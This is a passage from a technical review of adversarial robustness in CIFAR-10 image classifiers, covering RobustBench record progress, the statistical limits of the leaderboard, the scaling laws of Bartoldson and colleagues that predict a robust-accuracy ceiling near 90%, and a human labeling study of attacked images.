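From Carmon and colleagues in 2019 to MeanSparse in 2024, the record rose by 15.75 points, or about 3.2 per year. The progress was very uneven:

| Year | Best robust accuracy at year's end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | – |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 4.2 |
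| 2025 to July 2026 | 75.28% | 0 |

An earlier pause of about two years ended with a better image generator, so the current pause doesn't prove that the method has reached its limit. RobustBench lists no transformer trained on the 300 million images, with or without MeanSparse. Wu and colleagues expected those images to help their model but didn't have access to them. The expense of runs this size also limits how many teams can attempt them.

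The gain per tenfold increase in images is harder to calculate because the record networks differ in many other ways. Comparing Carmon and colleagues with Gowal and colleagues gives 2.9 points per tenfold increase, but Gowal and colleagues' network was also seven times as large. Wang and colleagues reached higher robust accuracy than Gowal and colleagues with fewer images.

The *Initial Query* copy has better comparisons, between networks of the same design trained on one million and on 100 million generated images:

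| Network | 1 million | 100 million | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% | 0.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% | 1.3 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% | 1.0 |

These gains probably overstate the effect of the images, because the wide residual networks in the right-hand group trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 800. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids this problem by keeping training at 400 epochs. Increasing the number of generated images from 50,000 to 500,000 added 7.1 points, increasing it to 5 million added another 1.3, and increasing it to 50 million added another 0.4. The last gain is small partly because the training was short, though longer runs also gained almost nothing beyond 20 million images.

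### Limits of leaderboard evidence

All entries are tested on the same 10,000 images, so small differences in rank mean little. For a network with 75% robust accuracy, the standard error is 0.43 points. Comparing two networks on the same images is somewhat more precise, with a standard error of about 0.32 points for the difference if they differ on one image in ten. Peng and colleagues' 38-image lead over Wang and colleagues is then slightly more than one standard error, and MeanSparse's 31-image lead over the ViT-L/2 is slightly less than one. Gains of three or four points are far larger than this error.

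Researchers have also reused these test images for years, sometimes to choose settings. Wu and colleagues set aside no validation images and tuned their settings by test accuracy. Choosing among a handful of settings can't produce a gain of several points, but it can account for a few tenths of a point, which is the size of many differences near the top of the leaderboard.

Because the attack is fixed, defenders can also tune their methods to it. The maintainers can lower a score only after someone finds a better attack, and researchers have had less time to find one for newer records. The risk of an inflated score is greatest for methods like MeanSparse that interfere with gradients, and smaller for gains from more training on more images, because such training leaves the network's gradients as usable as before.

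Each RobustBench table also covers only one kind of attack. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), researchers changed only 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but by any amount. RobustBench networks trained against other attacks scored far below their leaderboard results. Lorenz and colleagues criticized the benchmark more broadly in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), they argued that AutoAttack alters images so much that its changes are easy to detect, and that its results depend on image resolution. These criticisms matter more for judging the security of a deployed system than for the question of training data, where using the same test at every sample size is enough for a comparison.

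Ranking by robust accuracy alone also hides differences in clean accuracy. MeanSparse leads the ViT-L/2 by 0.31 points of robust accuracy but trails it by 2.13 points on unaltered images, so the transformer is the better classifier for most purposes. The transformer's clean accuracy of 95.76% is still below the 99.5% of the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, though differences in architecture and pretraining may explain some of that gap.

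## Scaling laws and the estimated ceiling

The network that holds the current RobustBench record was developed using a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts performance from network size and amount of data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to find out whether scale alone could close the gap between a clean accuracy near 100% and a robust accuracy of about 70%. Their laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and a small study of human raters gave almost the same figure for people.

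### The training runs

Their seven datasets came from three generators. Five came from EDM, the diffusion model that Wang and colleagues had used, and differed in quality because they were made with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 noise-removal steps. One came from PFGM++, a related generator, and one from DG, which uses a second network to steer sampling towards realistic images. FID ranged from 35.5 for the five-step images to 1.65 for DG.

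They trained eight wide residual networks on these sets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million images, or at most 30 million for three of the sets. That gave 232 combinations of network and dataset.

Each run used fresh images throughout, none of them real photographs. A network saw almost every image exactly once, so the number of images in the scaling law is also the length of training. Language-model researchers fit their scaling laws in much the same way.

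### The fitted law

The main version of the law borrows its form from language models:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E' .$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from the network being too small, and the second is the loss from having too few training images. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images.

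The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

$$E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}, \qquad B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}.$$

Worse images raise the floor E′. They also lower B′, so adding more of them helps less. E′ rises from 0.56 with DG images to 0.67 with EDM's seven-step images (FID 6.8), while B′ falls from 7.5 to 5.6.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted A, B, E, α and β to the DG runs, then fitted the two quality exponents to three of the EDM sets. The law also predicted the results on two held-out sets. It fitted the worst set poorly, so they built a third, more complicated version that could fit all seven sets.

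Because β is so small, halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. In the agnostic theory for all distributions, excess error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

### What ten times as many images buys

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a linear formula that converts loss L into robust accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. They measured accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, which tends to give figures about one point higher than AutoAttack. Together, the two formulas show how more images affect a network of fixed size. The table assumes a network with 267 million parameters, the size of Wang and colleagues' network, and images of DG quality.

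| Training images | Loss from the data term | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.185 | 65.1% |
| 100 million | 0.109 | 70.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.064 | 74.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.038 | 76.1% |
| unlimited | 0 | 78.9% |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining data term by 41%. The first increase in the table adds nearly 6 points, the second about 3 and the third about 2. Only the first two rows lie within the range of the fitted runs.

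These gains come from more training as well as more images, since both increase tenfold together. When Wang and colleagues held training at 1,600 epochs, going from 5 to 50 million generated images improved their 28-layer network by only 0.9 points. Small networks also gain less than the formula suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues left out runs that trained a network with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, because such networks underfitted.

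Another 2024 paper, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a simpler curve for the effect of data. Certified accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the training-set size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. This can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the curve shows no sign of a plateau within the range of the experiments.

### A better-balanced record run

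A training run takes close to 7,822 × N × D floating-point operations. The usual constant for a language model is 6. The constant is larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training.

The law gives a best split between parameters and images for a given compute budget. Because α and β are nearly equal, both should grow roughly threefold for every tenfold increase in compute.

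By this standard, the earlier record network was too large for its data. Wang and colleagues trained 267 million parameters for 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images, or 100 million images counting repeats. Under the law's published constants, the optimal split of the same compute is about 93 million parameters and 290 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters at that budget, and it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. They interpreted this as consistent with the 2018 claim that robustness has a large sample complexity.

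The exact balance matters little, though, because the law predicts that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

Their record run used about seven times as much compute as Wang and colleagues. The network had 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million samples, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The samples included many repeats. The network went through three sets of 100 million generated images between one and a half and two times. One sample in eight was a real CIFAR-10 photograph, so the network saw each of the 50,000 originals about 1,250 times.

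For this run, the formula predicts 73.6% accuracy against PGD, perhaps one percentage point below the true value. The real photographs could explain the difference, since the runs used to fit the formula had none.

Another of their runs used no real photographs. The network trained once on each of 300 million generated images and reached 71.7%, a point above the previous record.

### The predicted ceiling

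With unlimited parameters and unlimited images, the loss falls to its floor, E′. For perfect images, with an FID of zero, that floor is 0.48, which converts to a robust accuracy of 89.8%, the ceiling "near 90%". With images only as good as DG's, the ceiling is 83.7%.

The same arithmetic divides the record network's errors by cause, if we remove the causes in the order shown:

| Cause | Share of missing robust accuracy |
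|---|---|
| Network too small | 4.4 points |
| Too few images | 5.6 points |
| Images not perfect | 6.1 points |
| Floor that remains | 10.2 points |

Unlimited images at an FID of zero would be equivalent to an endless supply of new CIFAR-10 photographs, so the law can also be used to answer the 2018 paper's question about CIFAR-10's size for this family of networks. With unlimited photographs, a 267-million-parameter network would reach about 85%, and better results would require a larger network.

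Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current at the time. With the published constants, the best use of that budget is a model with about 3 trillion parameters trained on 45 trillion images. Its predicted robust accuracy is 88.7%, still below their human estimate of 90.46%, which the main law never reaches.

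### How firm the ceiling is

The largest runs in the fit had 316 million parameters and 100 million images, except for one 300-million-image run used for the third law. The 10³⁰ figure requires extrapolating about 9,000-fold in parameters and 450,000-fold in images.

The ceiling also depends on the form of the law. The first of the three versions is a power law without a floor, fitted to the lowest loss at each compute budget. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. If the conversion line holds that far, these losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The power law's prediction is below the floors that the other two versions set for the same images (0.56 and 0.55). All three versions fit the existing runs reasonably well, so the runs can't establish that there is a floor.

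The height of the floor is also uncertain among the scaling laws that include one. The third law puts the loss for perfect images at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The ceiling also depends on the line that converts loss to accuracy. That line reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34, so the ceiling is below 100% only because the fitted floor is higher than that. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the line to losses well above 0.48 and give no confidence interval for the floor.

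An FID of zero is also a weaker condition than it sounds. FID compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and a generator that copied the reference photographs would score zero.

### An earlier law with a smaller slope

A few months earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training. Some runs used a million generated images and the others used none. They then fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute.

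Accuracy grew with compute to the power of 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which adds about 1.4 points at 60%. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute. Their best network reached 60.14%, and at that rate matching Wang and colleagues' 70.69% would take roughly ten million times the compute. (The exponent has only one significant digit, so this is very approximate.)

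But Wang and colleagues had already done it with about five times the compute of the largest run in the study. The main difference was that they used 50 million higher-quality generated images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that models trained with generated data had a much more favourable scaling law, and recommended more research into making and using such data. Under their law, extra compute improves robustness very little when the images are held nearly fixed.

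They also had trouble matching published results. Their version of Gowal and colleagues' recipe for a 70-layer network with a million generated images reached only 59.92%, compared with the reported 63.58%, despite careful checks of the code and settings. Such differences between implementations are as large as the gain Bartoldson and colleagues expect from more than a tenfold increase in compute.

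### The human study

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that their floor was real and came from the benchmark. CIFAR-10 scores an attacked image against its original label. If a change of 8/255 can make a horse look like a dog, a classifier that labels the image as people would will be marked wrong.

To check this, they took the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group labeled each attacked image as one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, labeled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

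The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the unaltered ones. GPT-4 got 44% right. If people labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling estimated from the scaling law.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between them stays at about 17 points.

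Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that 8/255 is a large change for such small images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), human observers correctly identified images altered by 8/255 as perturbed more than 80% of the time. However, people can notice much smaller changes than those that make them mistake an image's class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience mostly made the same mistakes as the model, labeling an attacked image of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain. But the test was informal, with two images and a short list of classes to choose from.

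### Does the human figure explain the ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters from one research group are too few to establish a figure like 90.46% precisely. They put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could contribute to the estimate.

A larger problem is that AutoAttack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people who then rated the images. An attack designed for human vision would presumably fool people more often, so 90.46% is probably too high an estimate of human robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. The figure also depends on the network, because a different one would fail on different images and produce different changes.

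The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, which means it misclassifies 632 of the 2,629 images even without an attack. Many of those may be poor photographs that people struggle with too. If so, the attack would look more harmful to people than it is.

The corrected score of 79.49% is also one-sided. Raters saw only the network's failures, so removing invalid images could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 successes may now look like another class to people even though the network still gives the original label, and those images would have to be removed too.

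This possibility also weakens the link between the human figure and the ceiling, because a network could still label the altered horse a horse even if it looks like a dog to people. An error is unavoidable only when an attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same image. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on certified accuracy from errors that no classifier can avoid, but its CIFAR-10 experiment uses a radius of 2/255, so it gives no figure for 8/255.

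If human errors explain the floor, robust networks should increasingly classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used a generative model to make 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. Each classifier matched a person's choice about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time. On images made to split other pairs of models, 17 further RobustBench classifiers agreed with people 67% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

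These images are much harder than ordinary photographs and aren't limited to small changes, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that attacks on a robust network can also fool people. But it makes the match between 89.8% and 90.46% look more like a coincidence. Refitting the law on valid images only would directly test whether the floor falls, but Bartoldson and colleagues don't report doing this.

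Invalid images may also affect training. In an example from their appendix, the ten-step attack used in training can turn a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network must then learn to classify as a horse. Part of the floor could therefore come from the training method, and changing the method might lower it.

### Results since 2024

No later result has come near the ceiling. The record is 75.28%, which Amini and colleagues reached by altering the same network without any new training.

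The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues is a better test of the law's constants. It has 302 million parameters and was also trained on 500 million samples, though these came from only 50 million generated images, with an FID of 1.82. For a wide residual network of that size, the law predicts 73.1% against PGD, or about 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer reached 74.97%, so changing the architecture and optimizer added about 3 points, more than the law predicts from ten times the compute. The constants and the ceiling derived from them therefore apply to only one family of networks and one training recipe.

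The compute required is enough to explain why the record has stalled since 2024. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss that scaling can remove. A run with ten times the compute of the record run would raise robust accuracy by only about 2.4 points, and it would need more than 10²² operations, as much as the whole scaling study used. No network on the leaderboard was trained with that much compute.

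If the benchmark were the limit, scores would stop rising even as budgets grew, different kinds of networks would converge on the same score, and the remaining errors would mostly be on images that people also get wrong. The human study shows that this point is still some way off. Invalid images account for about 7 of the 26.3 points that the record network was missing. The other 19 come from images that at least some raters could still recognize.
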